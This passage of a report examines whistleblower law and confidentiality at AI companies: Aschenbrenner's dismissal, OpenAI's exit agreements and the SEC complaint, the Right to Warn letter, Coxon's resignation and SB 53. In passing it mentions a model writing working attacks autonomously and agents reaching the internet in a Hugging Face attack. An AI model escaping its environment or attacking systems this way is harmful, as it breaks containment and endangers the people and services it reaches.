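The two accounts agree that OpenAI cited the shared document but conflict on whether the memo counted against him. The blogger thezvi concluded in *OpenAI #8* that the leak was at best a pretext if Aschenbrenner's story is true and complete. The lawyer's questions about loyalty support that reading. But employers often punish a second offence more harshly than a first, so OpenAI may have sincerely objected to the shared document and fired him over it only because he had already been warned about the memo.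 In that case, he would have kept his job without the memo, even though the leak was not a pretext.

### Which of his acts did the law protect?

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covered Aschenbrenner as an employee. The board members were probably proper recipients of the memo, since the section protects reports to people with authority over the employee. The content of his memo was harder to fit under the section, because he had warned that spies could steal the company's most valuable property, and no statute clearly required OpenAI to guard its weights well. He would also have needed reasonable grounds to believe that the weak security was illegal, but in the interview he talked about espionage rather than broken laws. California does require companies to take reasonable care of customers' personal data, so a memo about that data might have been a protected disclosure even though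 one about the weights was not.

This is unfortunate for him, because he had unusually good evidence of OpenAI's motive. If OpenAI really told him that it would have warned him instead of firing him if not for the earlier warning, then the memo was a contributing factor. OpenAI would have needed clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him without the memo, and by his account it had told him the opposite. If he had won, he could have sought damages and his job back. The 90-day presumption of retaliation would not have helped, because OpenAI fired him months after the memo.

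Aschenbrenner's claim over the shared document is even weaker. The document disclosed no violation of law, and section 1102.5 does not list outside researchers as protected recipients. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers only disclosures to officials, lawyers and courts. OpenAI also did not have to prove that the document contained a secret. Under at-will employment, it could fire him for sharing something harmless, or because it wrongly thought the document was sensitive.

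The securities statutes did not protect Aschenbrenner, because OpenAI was not listed and he had not reported a fraud to the SEC. He might have argued that firing him over the policy conversations broke California's law against employers controlling their employees' political activities. But a private chat about who will end up running AGI probably doesn't count as political activity, and the conversations seem to have been a minor ground for the dismissal. No court appears to have ruled on any of this. Aschenbrenner told Patel that OpenAI had no obligation to keep him on staff, which was roughly true under the law.

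### From confidentiality rules to lawsuits

A company's first defence against leaks is a set of rules about who may see and share information. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is mainly a guide to reporting problems, but it also lists conduct that staff should report. The list includes unauthorised disclosure to third parties, such as media leaks, as well as the use of unapproved communication channels and the mishandling of restricted data. Under the policy, taking documents outside the company's computer systems counts as theft "unless protected by law". Companies also limit who can open sensitive files, as OpenAI did with the slides that Aschenbrenner's readers could not see. These limits also help a company claim the files as trade secrets if it later sues.

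When a company investigates a suspected leak, it can usually see who opened, copied or shared a file, because it owns the accounts and computers. Aschenbrenner had shared his document from his work account, which made it easy to find. He says OpenAI's researchers sent safety ideas to outsiders all the time. If employees commonly share more than the written rules allow, a search of someone's old files will probably turn up a breach, and the company can choose whose files to search.

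AI companies usually punish leaks by firing the employee. *Meta Says It Has Fired 20 Employees For Leaking Information* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Meta fired about 20 employees in February 2025 for sharing confidential information outside the company, after recordings of internal meetings and memos had reached the press. Meta had warned staff in a memo the month before that it would fire leakers. A spokesperson told Quartz that leaking breaks the company's rules "no matter the intent". Meta did not reveal what had leaked or to whom, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the 20 had been trying to warn of a danger. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three more safety researchers, whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

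Dismissal can also cost an employee valuable shares. These usually vest, or become the employee's own, in stages over several years, and none vest before a date known as the cliff. Aschenbrenner lost his job just before his cliff. OpenAI still offered him the shares, worth close to $1 million, if he signed an exit agreement, but he refused. Two months later he published a widely read essay on the future of AI, which he then turned into an investment thesis for a hedge fund, according to Fortune (2025). Few employees can count on recovering this well. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* suggests that the risk of losing future payouts may keep OpenAI's staff from reporting.

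A company's last resort is to sue for trade-secret theft. It has to show that the information was a trade secret and that the defendant acquired, used or disclosed it improperly. Before trial, a court can order the defendant to return files or stay away from certain work. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer in August 2025, alleging that he had copied its secrets before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. The next month xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI's staff to get their knowledge. In February 2026 the judge dismissed the first version of that complaint, which described the departing employees' conduct but very little of OpenAI's, and allowed xAI to file another.

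Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems.

### Press leaks, transfers to rivals and warnings about risk

Company rules treat very different acts as leaking. When an engineer takes source code to a competitor, the competitor gains exactly what the owner loses, and no whistleblower law protects the engineer. The harm from a leak to a newspaper depends on what it contains, which might be nothing worse than an account of an embarrassing meeting. Someone who warns about a risk wants others to act on it, and can often explain it without revealing anything a competitor could use.

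American law mostly ignores these differences in motive and looks at what was disclosed and to whom, so it sometimes protects press leaks that have nothing to do with catastrophe. In July 2025, insiders gave Business Insider documents about an xAI project that asked more than 200 employees to record their faces and conversations to train its chatbot, Grok. Those employees were arguably complaining about their own working conditions. If they acted together, the National Labor Relations Act might have protected them for talking to a reporter, though handing over internal documents was riskier. The Act would not have protected an evaluator who told the same reporter that Grok could help build a weapon.

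Aschenbrenner's case doesn't fit any of these descriptions. He shared his document with other researchers to get their comments, which is an ordinary part of research. He didn't send it to the press or a rival, and he wasn't trying to raise an alarm.

### The case for strict secrecy

Companies have good reasons to be strict about leaks. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards and keep it indefinitely. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of unknown security flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks without human guidance. Some runs cost less than $50. A foreign government or criminal group with those weights could use them to attack hospitals or banks. Aschenbrenner's memo made much the same argument for tighter security, and Ding's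 conviction confirms that insiders steal AI secrets.

A well-meant warning can be dangerous too. To prove that a model helps with building a biological weapon, an evaluator might quote the mistakes the model corrected, and those corrections are close to instructions. Criminals can use a report on how testers got round a model's safeguards to do the same. The person who leaks such material may not realise which details matter, particularly if they are useful only when combined with other information. If every employee may decide alone what to publish, the one most inclined to publish decides for everybody, even when many colleagues have seen the same evidence and think publication reckless.

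Secrecy also helps people speak freely inside a company. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI made this argument in a June 2024 statement that thezvi quotes. Achiam wrote that staff at the leading AI companies had long been free to discuss the dangers of AGI in public, with their leaders' support, as long as they didn't share confidential information. Leaks put that arrangement at risk. If researchers expect newspapers to publish their candid memos, they will write fewer of them, and managers will show test results to fewer people. Fewer employees would then be able to notice a danger.

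Achiam was replying to an open letter known as the Right to Warn, which 13 current and former employees of AI companies had signed, six of them anonymously. They argued that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". Laws for whistleblowers did not help enough, they added, because those laws concentrate on illegal acts and much of the risk from AI was not yet regulated. They asked companies to do four things:

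- drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk
- set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- let staff raise concerns publicly if they protect trade secrets
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risk after other processes have failed

Achiam objected that the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose information. That overstates what the letter would allow, since the signatories accepted that staff should first use a proper internal and regulatory process once one exists. But until then, they would have let employees go to the public, and someone has to judge whether a process is adequate or has failed. Even thezvi, who is sympathetic to the letter, thought the fourth request asked a lot.

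The arguments for secrecy are strong when someone discloses model weights, weapon details or ways round safeguards to a rival or the general public. They are weaker against a report to a regulator, although regulators can also be hacked. They hardly apply to disclosures to a company's own directors, who are supposed to oversee its management. Patel suggested defending OpenAI's reaction to the memo on the grounds that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the chain of command, which is an argument about hierarchy, not secrecy.

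Many warnings also contain nothing useful to a spy. An employee might report, for example, that a company skipped a test it had promised to run. A broad confidentiality rule still discourages such warnings, because employees can't be sure what the company will later call confidential. Aschenbrenner removed what he thought was sensitive from his draft, but OpenAI objected to a planning date he had left in. A cautious colleague who heard about this would probably stop sending any drafts to outsiders.

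### Company policies for raising concerns in 2026

Companies can answer part of this criticism by giving staff a safe way to report problems. SB 53 now requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The five largest American developers differ in how much of their reporting policies they publish. The Future of Life Institute (2025) scored these policies out of ten in late 2025 and again in summer 2026.

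| Company | What outsiders can read | Late 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its own safety framework | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | A general policy that includes AI safety | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | A code of conduct and a harassment policy | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | No policy | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The scores cover 29 items, from reporting channels to the handling of investigations. A company gets no points for an item on which the institute found no information, so a low score can reflect secrecy rather than a bad policy. The institute also seems to have marked OpenAI too harshly on anonymous two-way communication. It gave the company no points, although OpenAI's policy describes a hotline through which its staff can question an anonymous reporter. Full marks there would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6,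 so the order of the top three means little.

Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025 and has since updated it. The policy lets employees report suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's framework for managing dangerous models, or ask informally whether something is a breach. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises AI employees, called the policy partial in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that a separate internal policy covers violations of law and of other company rules.

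Google DeepMind earned full marks for protecting responsible disclosure to the media, while Anthropic and Meta earned none. But Google has not published the policy, and much of its score depends on its answers to a survey. Meta has not published its general whistleblower policy either, and is drafting a procedure for AI risks. Reports under that procedure would ultimately go to its governance team, its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk, some of whom might have made the decision that the report criticises. The institute also thinks Meta's conduct undermines its policy. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta director who wrote a memoir critical of the company, faces a $50,000 penalty each time she breaks a non-disparagement agreement.

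xAI gave a brief reason in 2025 for keeping its policy private, telling the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it applied only to xAI employees. It did not answer the 2026 survey.

OpenAI was the first of the five to publish a policy, in October 2024, and it replaced the original three pages with 13 in January 2026. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged the new version the most comprehensive at any leading AI company. The same five questions apply to it as to a statute:

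1. The policy covers employees, contractors and anyone else who provides services to OpenAI. Former employees appear only in an appendix for the European Union.
2. Staff may report misconduct, and also any concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers or society, even if nobody has broken a law.
3. They may go to a manager, to the compliance team or to an anonymous hotline that OpenAI introduced in April 2024, the month it dismissed Aschenbrenner. They may also go to a government authority without telling the company. Journalists are not an option, except in limited circumstances in the EU.
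4. The person needs a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention.
5. OpenAI may discipline anyone who retaliates, but it promises the victim no compensation or reinstatement.

On the second question, the policy is much broader than section 1102.5. It would cover the evaluator who found that a model could help with a biological weapon, even though the company had broken no law. But while OpenAI investigates reports of misconduct, its review of a safety concern only checks that the right people are making the decision with enough information. If those people had read her report and still wanted to release the model, the review could end there.

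It is less clear how the policy would treat a memo like Aschenbrenner's. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that staff may report to a board member or a board committee, but the published policy does not list the board as a reporting channel. The compliance team can pass a concern to the board's safety committee, but AIWI noted that employees who disagree with the outcome have no stated way to take the concern to that committee themselves.

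The policy is weakest on the fifth question. AIWI points out that an internal policy creates enforceable rights only if the company expressly says so and the employment contract doesn't take those rights away, as at-will contracts usually do. An employee fired for a safety report that no statute protects could show that OpenAI had broken its promise and still have no legal claim. AIWI therefore advises employees to see an independent lawyer before they report anything serious, even internally. It cites research that found the worker had reported internally in more than nine out of ten corporate retaliation cases brought under federal law. This suggests that keeping a concern inside the company doesn't guarantee protection from retaliation. It doesn't prove that internal reports are riskier than external ones, because most people report internally first.

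## What departing employees may say, from OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements to Jacob Coxon's resignation

Former employees can't be fired for warning the public about a dangerous AI model, but until May 2024 those leaving OpenAI had to choose between the right to criticise the company and shares they had already earned. Although OpenAI dropped that demand under public pressure, people who leave AI companies still have a duty to keep secret what they saw at work. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he could say publicly that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, but he could not safely have published internal documents to prove it.

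### How OpenAI's exit agreements worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in holding-company units, which entitled them to a share of future profits. In its exit letter, OpenAI (2024) reminded departing employees that the contracts granting these units required them to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep even their vested units, although employees generally assume that vested equity is theirs for good.

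A release of claims is normally just a promise not to sue, and a new employee who noticed the condition would probably have read it that way. The document OpenAI handed to people on their way out went much further. The employee had to:

- give up almost every legal claim against OpenAI, known or unknown, including claims for retaliation against whistleblowers, as far as the law allows anyone to give these up
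- keep OpenAI's confidential information secret unless its chief operating officer consented in writing
- make no disparaging or derogatory statement to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation"
- hide the terms of the release from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family

In return, the employee kept the vested units and got nothing else. If OpenAI could show a breach, it could take back the units and claim damages and legal costs.

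The ban on disparaging statements is a non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids criticism of the company even when it reveals nothing secret. Such a clause is much stricter than defamation law, which punishes only false statements, because true statements can also be disparaging. OpenAI's clause had no end date. Vox, the news site that uncovered the agreements, reported that leavers could not even acknowledge that they had signed, in a passage quoted by the blogger Willison. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a former employee who stayed silent had no complaints or was bound by a contract. For example, when William Saunders of the superalignment team resigned in February 2024, he answered "no comment" to a question about his reasons.

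The waiver of whistleblower claims may have mattered as much as the ban on criticism, though it attracted less attention. A departing employee whom OpenAI had punished for a protected disclosure would have had to give up the right to sue over that punishment to keep pay already earned. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would forbid waivers of the rights it creates.

OpenAI also pressed departing employees to sign quickly. In at least two cases, it gave them seven days and resisted when they asked for more time to find a lawyer. After one employee got legal advice and refused to sign, OpenAI changed its threat. He might keep his units, but it would exclude him from future tender offers. Private companies occasionally hold these offers to let people sell their shares for cash, and his units would have been worth little to him if he could never sell them.

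A court might well have refused to enforce these terms. A contract normally binds only if each side gives something, and OpenAI was giving people what they already had. OpenAI could have replied that the units had come with this condition from the start. Beth Barnes, who signed the release when she left OpenAI and later founded METR, said in a comment reproduced by thezvi that lawyers had since told her it was unlikely to be enforceable. But few people would want to risk most of their savings to test this in court.

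Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit agreement. He had urged Sam Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety", and he resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted OpenAI to build AGI responsibly. He told OpenAI he could not sign because he thought the policy unethical. Refusing meant risking equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth, but he and his wife decided that his freedom to speak mattered more. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement that OpenAI's employees sign when they join, so refusing preserved his right to criticise the company but not to reveal its secrets. He eventually got the equity back.

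### What OpenAI withdrew in May 2024

Vox published its first report on 17 May. Altman apologised the next day, writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published documents that made his claim not to have known harder to believe. Altman had signed the holding company's founding papers, which gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' units, and Jason Kwon, another executive who apologised, had signed the exit letter. Equity was also a large part of what OpenAI paid its staff, and the company had used the provision since 2019, which makes it less likely that they overlooked it, though executives do sign documents they haven't read closely.

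On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel" vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement, NBC Los Angeles reported. It promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from the ones they had signed, unless the clause was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company had released a majority of past employees. Kelsey Piper, the journalist behind the Vox reports, thought the exception applied to OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever and probably to the leaders of Anthropic, who had left OpenAI in 2021, which would mean that some of the people best informed about OpenAI were still barred from disparaging it.

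The emails to former employees also differed. Some covered the whole release, while others mentioned only the clauses on disparagement and on recruiting OpenAI's staff. Jeremy Schlatter, who got the narrower version, noticed that he could now criticise OpenAI but apparently still couldn't reveal that he had ever been forbidden to. He asked for permission to mention it, and OpenAI agreed. Barnes was unsure how much legal weight an email from OpenAI carried, because the release could be changed only in a document signed by both sides. It probably carried quite a lot, since a court would be reluctant to let a company punish people for relying on its own written promise, though a cautious person would still have wanted a signed document.

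OpenAI kept control over sales of its units. In at least two earlier tender offers, it had let former employees sell up to $2 million each and current employees up to $10 million, according to CNBC reporting quoted by thezvi. The company said former employees had always been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked and that it did not expect this to change, but it did not rule out excluding critics.

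### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In June 2024, whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements. Their lawyers then wrote to the agency's chair on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" clients, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

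The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, which bans impeding people who want to contact the SEC. The rule's text, in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, prohibits even threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement, so OpenAI could not defend itself on the ground that it had never taken anyone's units. The rule exempts only certain agreements that protect legal advice.

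The whistleblowers' four allegations covered the contracts employees signed to get their jobs as well as those they signed on leaving, so the leaked exit release is only partial evidence of whether the allegations are true.

**Criticism to the SEC.** The whistleblowers alleged that the non-disparagement clauses contained no exemption for reports to the agency. The exit release barred disparaging statements to "any third party", which on its face includes the SEC. But an earlier paragraph allowed employees to give information to any state or federal agency, and the non-disparagement clause itself exempted rights that nobody can waive by contract. These provisions give OpenAI a reasonable defense. The whistleblowers could argue that someone with a week to sign might easily have missed how the two paragraphs, several pages apart, fit together, and that the rule forbids impeding people by any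 means, including a confusing contract.

**Consent to disclose.** The agreements allegedly required employees to get the company's permission before giving federal authorities confidential information. The paragraph in the exit release that required the chief operating officer's written consent made no exception for regulators, though OpenAI could again point to the earlier paragraph on government agencies. The whistleblowers relied on a 2015 case in which the SEC penalised KBR, an engineering company, over a confidentiality statement its employees had signed. KBR had to tell those employees that they did not need its general counsel's permission to approach the authorities. The SEC imposed the penalty even though KBR had agreed to correct the wording, so the changes OpenAI made in May 2024 would not necessarily have protected the company.

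**Secrecy about the agreement itself.** An employee who thought the release broke the SEC's rule would have needed to show it to the SEC. The secrecy clause allowed disclosure where the law required it, but the law doesn't require anyone to become a whistleblower. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan's securities business paid $18 million over agreements that required clients to keep their settlements with the firm confidential.

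**Giving up rewards.** The SEC can pay whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects because of their information. OpenAI's release let employees inform the authorities but made them give up "any monetary or other recovery" if an agency pursued claims on their behalf. This wording could easily have persuaded departing employees that they could not collect a reward, though OpenAI might argue that a reward is not a "recovery" in this sense. The SEC had penalised several companies for similar waivers, including BlueLinx and Health Net in 2016. This looks like the hardest allegation for OpenAI to answer, because permission to talk to the SEC does not restore a waived reward.

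OpenAI responded by pointing to its whistleblower policy, according to Legal Dive, a news site for company lawyers. OpenAI did not publish that policy until October. The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said the SEC had replied to the complaint, but The Washington Post could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). The SEC usually keeps investigations confidential unless it brings a case, so the lack of an announcement does not show whether it investigated.

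Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator, wrote to Altman asking for the revised agreements and the number of SEC investigations OpenAI had faced since 2023 (Grassley, 2024). He also asked how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. That count would have been useful, though a low one could have meant either that the consent clause was a formality or that it had put people off asking.

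Even a complete victory at the SEC would have had a narrow effect, because Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the agency about securities law. It would not have protected an employee who told a newspaper or another regulator that a model was dangerous.

### The Right to Warn letter

Twelve days after OpenAI's message to former employees, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) sought broader freedom to speak in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked all the leading AI companies to let staff criticise them publicly over risks and, as a last resort, reveal confidential information about those risks.

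Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. All four current employees and two of the former ones signed anonymously. The two signatories from outside OpenAI were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who then worked there and had previously worked at Anthropic. Nanda said that he had no complaint about either company and had signed partly to show that the letter was not only about OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

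OpenAI had already promised to drop its non-disparagement clauses. But the signatories also wanted companies not to punish critics by "hindering any vested economic benefit", which would rule out excluding them from tender offers.

The signatories objected to whistleblower law mainly because it focused on illegal acts. Jacob Hilton, one of them, gave an example of what the law could miss. OpenAI had published a framework for testing its models for dangerous abilities. If the company gave testers too little time to do the work properly, they might be able to complain only to OpenAI.

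Within six weeks, a newspaper reported a similar case, in which employees said OpenAI had "squeezed" its safety testing of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date, as Grassley noted in his letter. Breaking a voluntary promise about testing was not in itself illegal, so section 1102.5 would probably not have protected an employee who reported it to the state attorney general. SB 53 now requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so the same complaint could concern a violation of law, at least where the framework promised adequate testing. The signatories' argument is therefore weaker in California than it was in 2024, though it still applies to any danger that a company's framework leaves out.

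Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected that the letter would let safety staff decide alone what was safe to reveal. He also expected its demands to backfire, because product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if they thought those researchers might later denounce a launch in public. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had asked for her view on launches even though they knew she might delay them, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience shows that safety staff can have influence without losing access, but she was describing objections raised inside the company, while Achiam was worried about disclosures outside it.

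Saunders and another signatory, Daniel Ziegler, defended the request to protect public disclosures. In thezvi's summary, the request was meant to push companies to create a proper confidential process. A company would probably not bother if failing to do so had no consequences, so employees had to be able to go public as a last resort.

That is a good argument about incentives, but it does not improve an individual's judgement when only the last resort is left. thezvi suggests narrowing the dispute by separating three punishments: firing people, taking their equity, and suing them for damages. A company could keep the right to fire someone who reveals confidential information and still promise not to ruin them financially. The risk of losing their job would discourage employees from leaking carelessly, but someone convinced of a serious danger could accept that risk more easily than the risk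 of bankruptcy.

Achiam thought it would have been enough to ask for protection for "discussions of risk without confidential material". Coxon's resignation two years later showed that a warning without confidential material can have an effect.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Coxon announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026, after three years of research at Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He thought they cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. He predicted AI systems that could "hack anything" and acquire real power, and warned that some people working on AI believed it could threaten human life by the end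 of the decade. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

The posts, as MPR News describes them, revealed nothing that looks confidential, such as test results, details of an unreleased model or an account of a particular decision. Coxon came closest to inside information when he described what people in the industry believed, but AI researchers had been discussing such fears in public for years. He supported his prediction by pointing to progress that "we have all witnessed".

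It is less clear what Coxon had promised the two companies. He almost certainly owed both of them confidentiality, since confidentiality agreements are standard in the industry and OpenAI's continue after employment ends. His posts would have broken any ordinary non-disparagement clause, so presumably he had not signed one that still applied, or he did not expect anyone to enforce it.

Coxon did lose money by leaving. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that his stock options would have vested two months later, at about the time Anthropic went public. But employees who leave before their options vest usually lose them, and Coxon would have lost his even if he had resigned silently. Kokotajlo, by contrast, had already earned the equity that OpenAI threatened to take from him unless he stayed silent.

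Neither company commented immediately. Inside Anthropic, the announcement set off a flood of messages, according to Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. His reply was not a company statement, but it was arguably more informative than the resignation, because he would know if a plan existed.

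Coxon took his concerns to the New York City Council in October. A witness at a public hearing can give opinions as freely as on social media, but an invitation to testify does not cancel a confidentiality agreement. Section 1102.5 could have protected his testimony only if he reasonably believed that it showed a violation of law, and the federal immunity for trade secrets does not cover an open hearing. A subpoena can help a witness more than an invitation can. OpenAI's 2024 release, for example, let former employees comply with a valid order from a court or an authorised government agency, as long as they disclosed only what the order required.

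### Opinions without evidence

Confidentiality agreements and non-disparagement clauses restrict different things, as the following invented remarks to a newspaper illustrate. The last two remarks contain information the company has not published.

| Remark by a former employee | Confidentiality agreement | Non-disparagement clause |
|---|---|---|
| "The company is reckless." | Allows it | Forbids it |
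| "Its published safety report is much too thin." | Allows it | Forbids it |
| "We had four days to test the new model, and we didn't finish." | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| "The new model did very well in our safety tests." | Forbids it | Allows it |

When OpenAI gave up its non-disparagement clauses, it freed its former employees to make the first two remarks. The third, which would be the most useful to the public, remained forbidden. Barnes listed confidentiality agreements first among the things that discourage researchers from criticising AI companies, because they rule out any criticism based on what someone saw inside the company. She also mentioned informal pressure, such as a company becoming less willing to collaborate with a critic or making life harder for the critic's former colleagues.

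The public therefore has to judge a warning mainly by the person who gives it. Coxon's readers could see that he had worked at two leading companies and had given up money to leave, which is good evidence of his sincerity. But he could still be wrong, and other researchers with the same access have stayed in their jobs. Without the facts behind the warning, readers can't tell whether he had seen something alarming at work or had drawn pessimistic conclusions from public news.

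A company can also easily survive a general accusation. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Coxon believed that the race was taking priority over safety. Both statements are too broad to check, but a single testing schedule, with the dates on which managers shortened it, could have helped settle the matter for one model. Secrecy can hurt the company too. If Anthropic had strong internal evidence that Coxon was wrong, it might have had to reveal its own secrets to prove it.

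Members of Congress could ask about particular dates and decisions in the Hugging Face incident that summer because the companies and outside investigators had published details of the attack. Coxon reached far more people than METR's report is likely to, but he gave no comparable details for them to ask about.

A warning like Coxon's can still be useful to the authorities. An attorney general can't sue a company because a researcher is frightened, but can interview the researcher and subpoena the records. This also avoids the danger Achiam described, since officials can study a test result without publishing it. It works only if the researcher can answer their questions safely. Under section 1102.5, Coxon's protection would have depended on whether he had reason to think that Anthropic was breaking the law, and he had accused it of recklessness, which is not necessarily illegal.

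## Whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 and in New York

Jacob Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, which a company can do without breaking any law. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected some AI employees who report such dangers. Its whistleblower provisions are in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code, separate from its rules on safety frameworks and incident reports. They cover only reports made to certain officials or inside the company, so they would not have covered Coxon's posts on X. New York has no whistleblower law specific to AI, but its general whistleblower law protects more people than SB 53 does and covers reports of smaller dangers.

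### Reports of lawbreaking and reports of danger

SB 53 has two tiers of whistleblower protection. The first covers any employee who reports a violation of the act, because section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, already protects reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 made some practices illegal that were previously only bad practice. According to LawAI, employees can now report a company for, among other things, making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, failing to publish transparency reports, keeping incidents from the state, and departing from its own safety framework.

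This would have improved Leopold Aschenbrenner's position. When he wrote his memo in 2023, no statute clearly required OpenAI to guard its model weights well. A large developer must now describe in its framework how it secures unreleased weights, and must do what it describes. An employee who wrote a memo showing that the developer doesn't do this would therefore be reporting a violation of law.

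The second tier is for dangers that break no law, and only a covered employee can use it. The California Legislature defined a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Below are the answers to the five questions for each tier.

| Question | Violation of SB 53 | Danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected? | Any employee | Covered employees of frontier developers |
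| For disclosing what? | Any breach of the act | A "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk |
| To whom? | Any government agency, a boss, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a boss, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem |
| On what belief? | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable cause to believe |
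| With what remedy? | Damages, reinstatement, lost wages, a penalty of up to $10,000, injunctions, legal fees | Injunctions and legal fees; probably damages, though the act does not list them |

A covered employee can report a risk before anything has happened, while their employer mostly has to report an incident only after it has hurt someone. State officials decided that the attack on Hugging Face was not a critical safety incident. Even so, a covered employee at OpenAI who noticed the agents reaching the internet in May could have reported the danger in June. The employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe that such agents might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. LawAI criticises the act for relying on a vaguely defined group of employees for these warnings instead of requiring them from the company.

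As worded, the second tier covers reports made before any harm occurs, because a covered employee may report a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, and a risk exists before the harm does. State Senator Scott Wiener, the act's author, told San Francisco Public Press that employees could report "before or after" harm. The outlet, which investigated the act in December 2025, nevertheless reported that it mostly protects employees only after someone has died or been hurt. It pointed to the four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which involve actual harm, but the act uses that term to define who is a covered employee, not what the employee may report.

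Section 1107.2 has caused similar confusion. It repeats the act's rule that a fall in share prices is not property damage. San Francisco Public Press read it as a limit on what a whistleblower can recover in court, but the section does not deal with compensation.

### Who counts as a covered employee

An evaluator who tests whether models can help with weapons is a covered employee under any reading of the definition, but it is uncertain which other staff are covered. LawAI thinks the definition could include everyone with some responsibility for information security, or only the few members of a safety team who work on catastrophic risks. It expects that most people whose work relates to safety are covered, but a court may have to decide.

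The act makes this harder by defining "critical safety incident" twice. Under the reporting rules, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, while under the Labor Code chapter it also counts if it results in property damage or loss. The Labor Code definition also covers any foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data), whereas the reporting rules cover only the largest ones.

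The mismatch looks like a late editing mistake. According to San Francisco Public Press, lawmakers removed a duty to report code theft that caused no physical harm, but they seem not to have changed the Labor Code to match. This helps security engineers because stolen weights are arguably lost property, so an engineer who guards them is responsible for addressing the risk of a critical safety incident, and is therefore a covered employee, even if a theft would injure no one. But if someone copies the weights and no one is injured, the company may stay silent, and she can go to the Attorney General only if she reasonably believes that the theft creates a catastrophic risk or that the company has broken the law.

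Frontier developers must tell covered employees about their rights. They can display a notice in every workplace, with an equivalent for new and remote staff, or they can send each covered employee a written notice every year and collect an acknowledgement. A company that sends individual notices has to decide who should get one, and an employee who acknowledged a notice would have good evidence that the company considered them covered. Displaying a notice doesn't require the company to decide who is covered, which may be one reason to prefer it.

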